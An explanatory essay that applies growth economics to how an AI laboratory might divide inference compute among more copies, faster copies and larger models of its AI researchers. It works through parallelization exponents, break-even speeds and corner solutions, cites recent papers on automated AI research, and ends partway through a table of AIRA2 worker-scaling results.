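# How to divide inference compute between the number, speed and size of AI researchers

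## What is being divided, and why do copies, speed and size compete?

An AI laboratory that uses its own models as researchers can use its chips to run many copies of a model side by side, fewer copies that each work faster, or fewer copies of a larger and more capable model. All of these draw on the same inference compute, the computing capacity that runs trained models, so getting more of one means giving up some of another.

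The question belongs to a young branch of growth economics that studies how AI progresses once AI systems do much of the research. Writers in this field tend to assume an answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that a laboratory with more inference compute will run more instances of its models and keep the compute per instance unchanged. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) speculates that laboratories will want copies and speed about equally.

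The compute being divided is growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. But the paper has almost no data on what laboratories spend on inference for research.

### Tokens, parameters and copies

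The AI researchers are large language models, which read and write text in tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, and an English word averages about one and a third tokens. A model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. To produce one token, the chips perform roughly two arithmetic operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every parameter the model uses. The new token is added to the text, and the process repeats for the next one. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so "model size" here means the number of parameters used per token.

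A copy is one such stream of text, with its own task and its own record of what it has read and written. Once a laboratory has trained a model, it can run many copies. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. Somebody writes the code once and a million workers can use it at the same time, but they still need a million computers. Economists call goods like the code nonrival. A model's parameters are also nonrival, but the chips are not. A single set of parameters loaded into memory can serve hundreds of copies at once.

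Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the hardware used to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words per second. A rough calculation, not Forethought's, shows how such a number arises. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, while running the model takes about two for each token of output. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days. The same chips, at the same utilization, could then produce about 5 million tokens per second, enough for some 400,000 copies at ten words per second. The model's size does not affect the result, because a larger model needs proportionally more compute for both training and running.

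### The budget

The compute that a group of copies uses each second is a product:

compute used = copies × tokens per second per copy × operations per token

The units can be made friendlier. Let N be the number of copies. Let s be serial speed, counted in multiples of human thinking speed, which Dean takes to be about ten words per second. Let m be model size relative to some reference model, so that a model with twice the parameters has m = 2. If K counts how many copies of the reference model the laboratory could run at human speed, the budget becomes

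N · s · m ≤ K

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a more compact version of the budget above. It calculates the number of copies by multiplying inference compute by the quality of the algorithms and dividing by the compute that one copy needs. That last term combines speed and size, which the budget above separates.

A laboratory that can run 10,000 copies of the reference model at 10 times human speed has a K of 100,000, and it can divide that budget in many other ways.

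| Use of the budget | Copies (N) | Speed (s) | Size (m) | N · s · m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 100,000 |
| More copies, each slower | 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Faster copies, fewer of them | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Model twice as large, half the copies | 5,000 | 10 | 2 | 100,000 |
| Model twice as large, half the speed | 10,000 | 5 | 2 | 100,000 |

In each of the top three rows, the copies together produce the same amount of text over ten days, equal to a million researcher-days of work at human pace. The rows differ in how much of that work can build on earlier steps. At human speed, 100,000 copies work in parallel, but none can follow a line of thought for longer than ten days. At 100 times human speed, each copy gets through 1,000 days of consecutive thought in the same period, but only 1,000 copies are running. The larger model produces half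 as much text in total, which the laboratory accepts in the hope that the text is better.

This simple budget assumes that the hardware is used equally well at every setting, which is not true in practice. Dean works through a forecast cluster of 1,000 specialised chips running a model of 10 trillion parameters. The cluster can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Those figures imply totals of about 20 million and 1.35 million tokens per second, so at the extremes, raising speed reduces the number of copies far more than the simple budget implies. Operations per second are also a usable but rough unit for K. A data insight of November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

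### Elasticity and the production of ideas

The budget shows how much compute each option uses. To compare the options' value, we can use elasticity, the economic term for the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If output is a power of the input, Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a at every scale. With a = 0.5, increasing the input by one percent raises output by about half a percent, and multiplying the input by a hundred multiplies output by ten.

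Logarithms simplify such relations by turning multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of the laboratory's budget of 100,000 is 5. At the starting point, that is the sum of 4 (for 10,000 copies), 1 (for tenfold speed) and 0 (for the reference model). With 1,000 copies at hundredfold speed, the sum is 3 + 2 + 0, which is still 5. On logarithmic axes, a power function is a straight line whose slope is the elasticity.

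The standard account of how research effort turns into progress comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995. In the form that Jones uses in the 2021 paper, it reads

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers. In work on AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level.

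The exponent λ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to the number of researchers working at a given moment. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's work, an effect called "stepping on toes". *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) traces this effect to the nonrivalry of ideas. A second factory that repeats the first one's work doubles the supply of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first one's work adds almost nothing, because the same blueprint doesn't need to be invented twice.

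The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the earlier *Growth and Ideas*, Jones compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Density therefore doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled a little over four times, and four divided by twenty gives the β of roughly 0.2 that Jones reports (assuming λ is 1). For the American economy as a whole, β is about 3, which means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises much more steeply.

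Many authors write the same function as dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ, with φ equal to 1 − β. A positive φ means that old discoveries help researchers make new ones, and a negative φ means that new discoveries get harder to make faster than accumulated knowledge can compensate. On Jones's numbers, φ is positive for chips and negative for the whole economy.

### A formula for research labor

Jones's R makes no distinction between a team that grows and a team that speeds up. For AI researchers that distinction is the whole question, so the formula needs an exponent for each way of spending compute:

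L = N^λ · s^μ · m^γ

L is effective research labor, a single index of the work all the copies do together. It replaces R^λ in Jones's function.

As before, the parallelization exponent λ is the percentage increase in labor from one percent more copies. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many copies to double its labor. How far λ is below 1 is an empirical question.

The speed exponent μ is usually set to 1, because if every copy runs twice as fast, the group does two days' work in one with no extra duplication. A fast copy can also read the result of its first task before starting its second, which isn't possible when two copies do the tasks at the same time. Setting μ to 1 assumes that everything the copies wait for, such as experiments, speeds up too.

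The capability exponent γ reflects both how much more capable a model becomes as it grows and how much more research a more capable model gets done. At γ = 1, a copy of a model twice the size would do twice the work. Cunningham and colleagues use a related formula, C^γ · K, where C is a measure of capability and K is inference compute. Their γ applies to capability rather than parameters, so its values do not carry over directly. Their formula also does not separate copies from speed, since K covers both.

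Constant exponents are a strong assumption, and two recent papers criticize it for different reasons. Trammell objects to a λ that stays the same however large the workforce becomes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others, but a constant λ implies that enough of them could. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to a single index of labor that lets quantity substitute for quality. Such an index implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The formula above has this property too, because enough extra copies make up for any shortfall in m as long as λ is positive. It is a reasonable starting point for modest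 changes to a laboratory's current split, but it becomes less reliable the further a proposed split is from anything a laboratory has tried.

### Interior optimum and corner solution

The best split makes L as large as possible within the budget. The answer to such a problem can take two different forms, and an example with one variable shows both. Suppose a copy has ten hours to divide between writing code and testing it, and spends x of them writing.

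If the value of the result is the hours spent on code times the hours spent on tests, x · (10 − x), neither is worth anything without the other. The best choice is five hours of each, for a value of 25. Moving an hour in either direction lowers the value to 24. This is an interior optimum, a point between the limits where a small shift gains nothing.

Now suppose that the hours simply add up, and an hour of writing is worth two of testing. The value is 2x + (10 − x), which rises with every hour moved to writing, so the best choice is to write for all ten hours. This is a corner solution, because the value is still rising when x reaches the ten-hour limit.

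The two kinds of answer respond differently to errors in the assumptions. If writing counts for somewhat more in the product, say x² · (10 − x), the best choice moves from 5 hours to about 6.7. In the additive case, cutting the worth of a writing hour from 2 to 1.1 changes nothing, but cutting it to 0.9 changes the best choice from ten hours of writing to none. Someone who expects a corner therefore needs to know only which side of the threshold the true value is on. For AI researchers, the corners are physical or practical limits, such as the highest speed the hardware can reach or the smallest model that can do the work.

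### What stays fixed

The simplest version of the problem makes three assumptions. The laboratory has already trained models of several sizes, so choosing a larger one uses more compute only when it runs. Total inference compute, K, is fixed. Tadepalli also assumes that physical compute is fixed, because new chips arrive too slowly to matter over the short periods in question. The compute for experiments, meaning the training runs and tests that the AI researchers order, is a separate stock of constant size.

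Under these conditions, β does not affect the choice, because the stock of ideas at any given moment is the same however the laboratory divides its budget. The split that gives the most effective labor therefore also gives the fastest progress, however hard new ideas have become to find. A real laboratory can also move chips between uses. In Dean's forecast for 2027, the leading company uses about 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, and it is free to change those shares.

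## Why do constant exponents put everything into one option?

The simple budget N · s · m ≤ K leaves out the extra compute that each token costs at high speeds. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how speed and cost trade off for popular models. Two exponents make room for this:

N · s^a · m^b = K

The compute exponent of speed, a, is the percentage rise in compute per copy when the copy's speed rises by one percent. It equals 1 if compute per token stays the same as speed rises, and it exceeds 1 if faster tokens take more compute. The exponent b is the corresponding percentage for size. Arithmetic per token grows in proportion to model size, m, so b is close to 1 unless large models use the hardware noticeably better or worse than small ones. We use an equals sign because a laboratory that wants the most labor has no reason to leave compute idle.

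### Straight lines in logarithms

Taking logarithms of the labor formula and of the budget gives

ln L = λ ln N + μ ln s + γ ln m

ln K = ln N + a ln s + b ln m

Both equations are linear in the logarithms, each of which has a constant weight. *A tutorial on geometric programming* (Boyd, Kim and colleagues, 2007) uses the same change of variables to solve engineering design problems with thousands of variables.

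Suppose the laboratory has one percent more compute. If it runs one percent more copies, it gets λ percent more labor. If it speeds up the existing copies, they run 1/a percent faster, which yields μ/a percent more labor. If it uses a larger model, it gets γ/b percent more labor. The best use of the extra compute is the option with the largest of λ, μ/a and γ/b.

These three numbers are the same wherever the laboratory starts. If moving compute from copies to speed raises labor once, repeating the same proportional move raises it by the same factor, so the laboratory should continue until it hits a limit. For example, take the earlier budget of 100,000 and use the reference model throughout, with λ = 0.5, μ = 1 and a = 1. Each tenfold shift from copies to speed multiplies labor, L, by 3.16. 100,000 copies at human speed give an L of 316, 10,000 copies at 10 times human speed give 1,000, and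 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed give 3,162.

Diminishing returns to copies do not lead to a balance here, unlike in most economic problems, because each successive doubling of speed requires giving up fewer copies. With 10,000 copies at tenfold speed, the laboratory must give up 5,000 copies to double the speed. With 1,000 copies at hundredfold speed, it must give up only 500. Each copy contributes more when there are fewer of them, but the laboratory also gives up fewer, and the two effects cancel exactly.

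The same reasoning applies to size. Starting again from 10,000 copies at tenfold speed, a laboratory could switch to a model twice as large. If it halves the number of copies to free the compute for this, labor rises only if γ is above 0.5, the value of λ. If it halves the speed instead, labor rises only if γ is above 1.

### The textbook rule and why it fails here

Economists call a product of powers like L a Cobb-Douglas function, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who used one in a 1928 study to compare the productivity of capital and labor in the United States. The well-known rule for dividing a budget between the inputs of such a function never puts the whole budget into one input.

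*The Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, a chapter of the textbook *Agricultural Production Economics*, covers a farm that buys two inputs at fixed prices, so its total cost is the sum of each input's price times its quantity. It derives the cheapest mix for a given output, in which spending on each input is proportional to its exponent. Li's teaching note *Eco311 Optional Reading* works out the case where the exponents sum to one, so each input's share of spending equals its exponent.

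For some decisions about AI compute, the best division is in proportion to the exponents. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers one such decision, in which the compute for training a model and the compute for running it add up to a total. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute makes up for a tenfold cut in inference compute. A laboratory that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference can then switch to 10 of each with no loss of performance, which reduces its total from 101 to 20. If the exponent on training is instead twice the exponent on inference, the best division of 300 units is 200 for training and 100 for inference. One use should get ten times as much compute as the other only if its exponent is ten times as large.

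The table below applies both kinds of budget to the same labor formula, L = N^0.5 · s. The numbers are invented, and both budgets include the point with 100 copies at a speed of 200.

| Copies (N) | Speed if costs add (N + s = 300) | L | Speed if costs multiply (N · s = 20,000) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 25 | 275 | 1,375 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
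| 225 | 75 | 1,125 | 89 | 1,333 |

When costs add, labor is highest in the row the rule picks, which spends a third of the budget on copies and two thirds on speed, in the ratio of the exponents 0.5 and 1. When costs multiply, labor instead keeps rising as the number of copies falls to one.

A laboratory needs extra compute to speed up each copy, so raising the speed takes more compute when there are more copies, and adding a copy takes more compute when copies are fast. An additive budget would describe a laboratory that could speed up all its copies for a fixed amount of compute, however many it ran.

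Diminishing returns don't explain the difference. In the textbook chapter's function y = x₁ · x₂, each exponent is 1, so doubling both inputs quadruples output. When each input costs a dollar per unit, the best purchase is still an equal amount of each. For copies and speed, the best choice is to put everything into one option, even when the exponent on copies is 0.5.

As a result, the exponents can't be estimated from how laboratories spend their inference budgets. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a firm minimizes its costs, the share of spending on an input equals that input's elasticity. They apply this to researchers' salaries, experiment compute and inference compute, whose costs add up in a laboratory's accounts. Spending within the inference budget can't be divided this way. If 1,000 copies run at 100 times human speed, the same compute provides both the copies and their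 speed, so no share of it belongs to speed alone.

### The break-even for speed

To compare speed with copies, leave model size fixed. The budget then allows N = K / s^a copies, and putting this into the labor formula gives

L = K^λ · s^(μ − aλ)

Labor rises with speed if μ is greater than aλ. With μ = 1, speed is the better use of compute when

a < 1/λ

and copies are the better use when a is above 1/λ. At the break-even itself, every split gives the same labor.

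For λ = 0.5, the break-even is 2. At that value, a copy that runs twice as fast uses four times the compute, so the lab can run only a quarter as many. At the old speed, a quarter of the copies would do half the work, and doubling the speed exactly makes up the loss. The table gives the break-even for other values of λ and the largest increase in compute that would justify doubling the speed.

| λ | Break-even a | Compute per copy at double speed | Compute per token at double speed |
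|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | no increase |

A laboratory should be willing to pay more for speed when parallel copies duplicate more of each other's work. In the bottom row, copies don't duplicate any work, so speed is worth having only if it doesn't raise the cost of a token. There is too little evidence on λ to tell which row applies.

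Near the break-even point, a laboratory loses little labor by making the wrong choice. Suppose λ = 0.6 and the laboratory makes every copy ten times faster, cutting the number of copies to stay within budget. If a = 1, labor rises 2.5-fold. If a = 1.5, it rises by only 26%, and if a = 2, it falls by 37%. The best choice switches from faster copies to more copies at a = 1.67, but the gain or loss from speeding up changes gradually around that value. Neither exponent is known precisely, but a laboratory that cannot tell which side of the threshold it is on may not lose much by choosing wrongly.

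### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives values for both exponents. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI system that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* had described the same multiples to five current or former employees of leading AI companies and asked them to assume that experiment compute would keep growing. Davidson and Houlden instead hold experiment compute constant and ask how much faster software progress would be, where "software" covers every source of AI progress except additional compute.

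In their model, labor and experiment compute together produce research, and labor's exponent, α, is 0.5. They set λ to 0.6. Extra copies suffer from both exponents, because they duplicate each other's work and because labor is only one of the two inputs. Extra speed avoids the duplication, so only α applies to it:

- 30 times more copies: 30^(αλ) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8
- 30 times more speed: 30^α = 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

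The product of the two is a speed-up of about 15. (The web version of the paper misprints the exponent on copies as α to the power λ. That would be about 0.66 and would give a speed-up of 9.4. The 2.8 that Davidson and Houlden report comes from the product αλ.)

Davidson and Houlden use this figure as one of several estimates. Their surveys of researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. For their simulations they chose a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems may have made the easiest improvements by then.

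They define the system as having both 30 copies and thirtyfold speed, so they don't need to compare how much compute each requires. But their exponents still imply that one is a better use of compute. If a = 1, thirty times more copies and thirty times more speed each require thirty times the compute, but speed yields a factor of 5.5 and copies a factor of 2.8. The share α scales both exponents equally, so it doesn't affect which is better. The two break even at a = 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67, which equals 1/λ.

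The next table extends the calculation beyond the paper. In each row, the laboratory has exactly enough compute for the 30-by-30 arrangement, measured relative to one copy per researcher at human speed. The table compares the speed-up from that arrangement with the speed-up from putting all the compute into either copies or speed. The exponents are Davidson and Houlden's, and the values of a are assumptions.

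| a | Compute needed | All in copies | 30 copies at 30 times speed | All in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 7.7 (900 copies) | 15 | 30 (900 times human speed) |
| 1.67 | 8,700 | 15 (8,700 copies) | 15 | 15 (230 times human speed) |
| 2 | 27,000 | 21 (27,000 copies) | 15 | 13 (164 times human speed) |

The balanced arrangement is never better than both extremes, though it can tie with them. Model size doesn't affect this comparison because the copies are equally capable throughout. Elsewhere in the paper, Davidson and Houlden convert gains in capability into an equivalent number of extra copies.

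### Where the corners are

"As far as it goes" means something different for each option. The number of copies cannot fall below one. Speed has a ceiling because adding chips eventually stops making a single copy faster. Erdil's model includes hardware delays and limits on how quickly data can move through memory and between chips. Size can range from the smallest model that can do the work to the largest one the laboratory has trained.

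The best allocation depends heavily on which limit comes first. With a budget of 100,000, λ = 0.5 and a = 1, the formula gives a single copy running at 100,000 times human speed, or more than a million tokens per second. The fastest setting in Dean's forecast for 2027 is 1,350 tokens per second, roughly 100 times human speed. If that is the ceiling, the budget is enough for 1,000 copies at that speed.

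With all three options open, the laboratory starts from the lowest usable setting of each and puts compute into the option with the highest return until that option reaches its limit. It then moves to the option with the second-highest return, and so on until the compute runs out. At most one option ends up between its limits, because if two did, the laboratory could gain by shifting compute from the one with the lower return to the other.

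A laboratory at a corner can therefore look as if it values copies and speed about equally. The laboratory in this example runs a thousand copies, but it would trade nearly all of them for more speed if the hardware allowed it.

### What bends the lines

An interior optimum requires at least one of the lines to curve in the right direction. A line can curve if the quantity it plots is a sum of several parts. Boyd and colleagues show that a sum of power terms, unlike a single one, is a convex curve in logarithms, so its slope can only stay the same or increase. When compute per copy is plotted against speed in logarithms, the slope is a. If compute per copy is such a sum, a can rise as copies get faster but cannot fall.

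Suppose 10,000 copies at 10 times human speed cost the same and do the same amount of research as 100 copies at 1,000 times human speed. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed. With constant exponents in the labor formula, the midpoint does the same amount of research as either extreme. The midpoint also costs the same if the cost is a single product, but it costs less if the cost is a curved sum, which makes it the better choice.

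When a rises with speed, the break-even formula still applies, but it now gives the speed at which to stop. As an invented example, let a copy running at s times human speed use s + s²/50 units of compute. At low speeds the first term dominates and a is close to 1, while at high speeds the second term dominates and a approaches 2. With λ = 0.6, the laboratory should raise the speed until a reaches the break-even of 1.67, which happens at 100 times human speed. Halving or doubling that speed lowers labor by only about 3%. With λ = 0.7, the best speed is 37.5 times human speed. With λ = 0.5, a never quite reaches the break-even of 2, so the optimum is again a corner, at the highest speed the hardware allows.

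The returns to size can also change as models grow. If γ declines, because each doubling of size adds less capability than the one before, the best size may lie below the largest model available. If γ increases, the case for an extreme gets stronger.

Diminishing returns to total labor do not change the best split. Whitfill and Wu combine labor and experiment compute with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is low and experiments are scarce, additional labor is worth less, but the best split is still the one that produces the most labor, as with β. Scarce experiments would change the best split only if they held back fast copies more than numerous ones, or the reverse.

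A constant exponent is least plausible for the number of copies. With λ = 0.4, a team of 1,000 researchers does as much as 100 researchers working 2.5 times faster, which sounds reasonable. But the same exponent implies that the team does only as much as one researcher working 16 times faster, which is hard to believe. A λ that starts near 1 for small teams and falls as they grow would avoid this, and would also make it optimal to split compute between copies and speed. If a is 1.5, adding copies is the better use of compute until λ falls to 0.67, and adding speed is better after that.

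Trammell proposes a more abrupt form of curvature. In his model, effective research input is the smaller of the raw input and the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. He calls that amount "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example. Once a laboratory reaches this limit, the elasticity of labor with respect to copies drops to zero. Even if copies had been the best use of compute until then, the laboratory should put the rest into speed, size or raising the limit.

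## How much is one more parallel copy worth?

Writers on AI research use values of the parallelization exponent λ between about 0.3 and 0.75. At 0.75, a laboratory should double the speed of its copies only if each copy then uses less than 2.5 times as much compute. At 0.3, the limit is ten times. Most of these values are judgments, and the long record of human research narrows them less than one might expect.

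### What human research can reveal

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ to 3/4 and β to 2.4 for technology in the economy as a whole, and assumes that research effort grows by 4% a year, close to the 4.3% average for 1930 to 2015. In Jones's function, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology for progress to be steady. With these values, technology improves by 1.25% a year.

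A λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.6 implies the same 1.25%, and so does a λ of 1 with a β of 3.2. If the number of researchers grows and progress doesn't speed up, they may be duplicating one another's work or ideas may be getting harder to find, and the growth rates look the same either way. Historical growth can give the ratio of λ to β, but not λ itself. For an AI company, Davidson and Houlden assume a λ of 0.6.

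### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post by Greenblatt and Lifland on the AI Futures Project blog, compares three companies with the same total compute but very different workforces.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
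| Quality | nobody above today's median | like a leading AI company | all close to the best humans |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a year. If so, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who expects much less has to explain why today's workforce happens to be at the point where less labor would slow progress a lot but more would barely speed it up. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than humans would have the same grounds for expecting little from a workforce like ours.

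The number of workers grows fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second. Greenblatt and Lifland made the steps unequal to allow for penalties that get worse as a workforce grows. They note that this is roughly the same as assuming a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and of 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. Neither exponent was measured, and 0.9 followed by 0.37 would balance the two steps equally well. Their main assumption is that λ falls by more than half somewhere above a few thousand workers.

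With these two exponents, the break-even value of a is 1.43 below 4,000 copies and 3.33 above. The following calculation, which is not in the essay, assumes that λ drops suddenly at 4,000 copies. If a is 2, spending one percent more compute on speed adds 0.5% to labor, while spending it on copies adds 0.7% below 4,000 copies and 0.3% above. The laboratory should therefore run exactly 4,000 copies and put the rest of its compute into speed. This is true for every a between 1.43 and 3.33, so a laboratory could be unsure about a and still be fairly sure how many copies to run. If λ fell gradually instead, the best number of copies would shift gradually with a.

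Greenblatt and Lifland's compute figures fall outside that range. They suppose that a researcher at human speed uses a fifth of an H100, a common AI chip, and that one at 50 times human speed uses ten, which makes a equal to 1. With that value, even a λ of 0.7 favors speed. AutomatedCorp's compute could instead run 100,000 copies at 100 times human speed, close to the top speed in Dean's forecast. With a λ of 0.3, that would yield about 60% more labor. The essay's 200,000 copies are a forecast of what a company might have, not a number chosen to maximize labor.

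Greenblatt has also used a constant λ of 0.4, which is about the harshest penalty he has come across. He believes it comes from studies of software engineering. At that value, having 50 times as many workers would be worth about as much as having them work five times faster.

Several objections to the essay concern whether the two steps are alike. People who have only a week spend much of it getting started, so the step from a week to a year may be worth more than the step from a year to 50 years. A few outstanding researchers may also matter more than a high average. Going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp removes the outstanding people, while going to AutomatedCorp mostly adds more of a kind that NormalCorp already has. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that such differences are possible but doubt that they are large. Their essay can make a sharp collapse in the value of labor look unlikely, but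 it is much less useful for estimating λ, because all three properties of the workforce change together and a reader's intuition about the total cannot be divided among them.

### Why extra copies overlap

Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of finding a certain idea within a week, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy finds it is 19% with two copies, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Going from one copy to two nearly doubles the chance, which corresponds to a λ of 0.93. Going from ten to twenty raises it by only a third, which corresponds to a λ of 0.43. λ falls even though the copies don't get in each other's way or need any coordination.

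Real copies of one model are not independent. If they share a blind spot, twenty copies will fail on the same problems as one. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and regards the lack of diversity among today's AI instances as a severe limitation. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AI developers have solved this problem by the time of their scenario. Trammell expects a solution eventually, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains and developers could train copies to differ more than human colleagues do.

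Coordination may be easier for AI systems than for people. A new copy can start with everything a previous copy had read, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education or onboarding. Large human teams spend much of their time on training and sharing information. An exponent taken from human software projects could therefore be too low for AI researchers, because it reflects the time people spend on meetings and training. It could also be too high, because it includes the benefits of differences between people.

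*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a growing workforce can take on the most easily divided tasks first. The tasks left for later copies are then harder to divide, which is another reason to expect λ to decline with the number of copies.

### A ceiling on useful copies

Trammell's proposal of July 2026, a limit on the number of copies that current "parallelization technology" can coordinate, takes this decline to its end point. To see what it implies for a fixed budget, let Q be that number, keep the model size fixed, and assume that the ceiling applies to how many copies there are and not to how fast they think. Labor is then

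L = min(N, Q)^λ · s^μ

With μ = 1 and a below 1/λ, speed is the better use of compute from the start, and the laboratory reaches the ceiling only if speed hits its own limit first. With a above 1/λ, the laboratory adds copies at the lowest speed until it has Q of them. Further copies are useless, so the rest of the compute raises the speed to

s = (K/Q)^(1/a)

Economists call this a kinked optimum, because the graph of labor against copies has a corner at Q. The table shows a hypothetical case with λ = 0.6, a = 2, a ceiling of 10,000 copies and enough compute for a million copies at human speed.

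| Copies | Speed (multiple of human) | L with the ceiling | L without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 1,995 | 1,995 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2,512 | 2,512 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 794 | 3,162 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 251 | 3,981 |

Without a ceiling, the laboratory would run a million slow copies. The ceiling rules out 99% of them but lowers the best achievable labor by only 37%, because the laboratory can use the compute to run the remaining copies faster. Better coordination tools therefore add little here. Doubling Q raises labor by 7%, since every added copy slows all the others. If the laboratory ignored the ceiling and ran the million copies anyway, it would get only a tenth of the labor it could have had.

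When more copies can no longer use the extra compute, the laboratory can use it for larger models as well as faster ones. With a = 2, it should prefer size to speed if γ/b is above 0.5.

Whether speed gets around the ceiling depends on what causes it. Trammell names two bottlenecks, coordination and the serial depth of experiments. A million researchers have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together, and this is easier with fewer, faster copies. Experiments are slow for a different reason. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once without making each run much shorter. Fast copies have to wait for those runs too. If experiments set the ceiling, the derivation above overstates the value of speed, and a more capable model that chooses better experiments may be the only good use of the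 remaining compute.

The ceiling can also rise. In Trammell's analysis, the standard models of AI progress hold if parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows. If it lags moderately, progress still explodes, but later. If it lags badly, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Any lag means that the number of copies should grow more slowly than compute. If compute grows tenfold while Q only doubles, and a is 2, a laboratory at the ceiling should run twice as many copies, each about 2.2 times as fast.

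Amdahl's law, a standard rule of parallel computing, describes a smoother ceiling. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies it to people who work with AI agents. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel and the rest must happen in sequence, N workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

With p = 0.95, no number of workers can do the job more than 20 times as fast as one. In Liang's model, human judgment is the part that nobody can parallelize. Suppose instead that AI copies do the whole job, so that faster copies shorten the sequential part too. The best number of copies is then the one at which the elasticity of S equals 1/a, which gives

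N* = (a − 1) · p/(1 − p)

This extension is not Liang's. With p = 0.95, the best number is 19 copies at a = 2, about 10 at a = 1.5 and one at a = 1. With p = 0.999, it is about 1,000 at a = 2 and 500 at a = 1.5. The budget K does not appear in the formula, so a laboratory that gets more compute should use all the extra compute for speed, as it would at Trammell's ceiling. The best number of copies depends instead on how much of AI research has to happen in sequence, and reducing that share from 5% to 0.1% raises the number about fiftyfold when a is 1.5 or 2.

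### Eight workers and thirty competitions

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tests these ideas directly by varying the number of AI workers on the same set of machine-learning problems. The system keeps a shared collection of candidate solutions, each with a score. Whenever a worker becomes free, a central program usually gives it one solution to improve, favoring those with high scores. In 15% of cases, it gives the worker two solutions to combine. Each worker is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and fixes errors until it submits a new candidate. Workers don't wait for each other, and they exchange ideas only through the collection.

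The problems were 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. A system's score is its percentile on the human leaderboard. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave each configuration 72 hours per contest and repeated each contest three times. The main comparisons all use Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Workers | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
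|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
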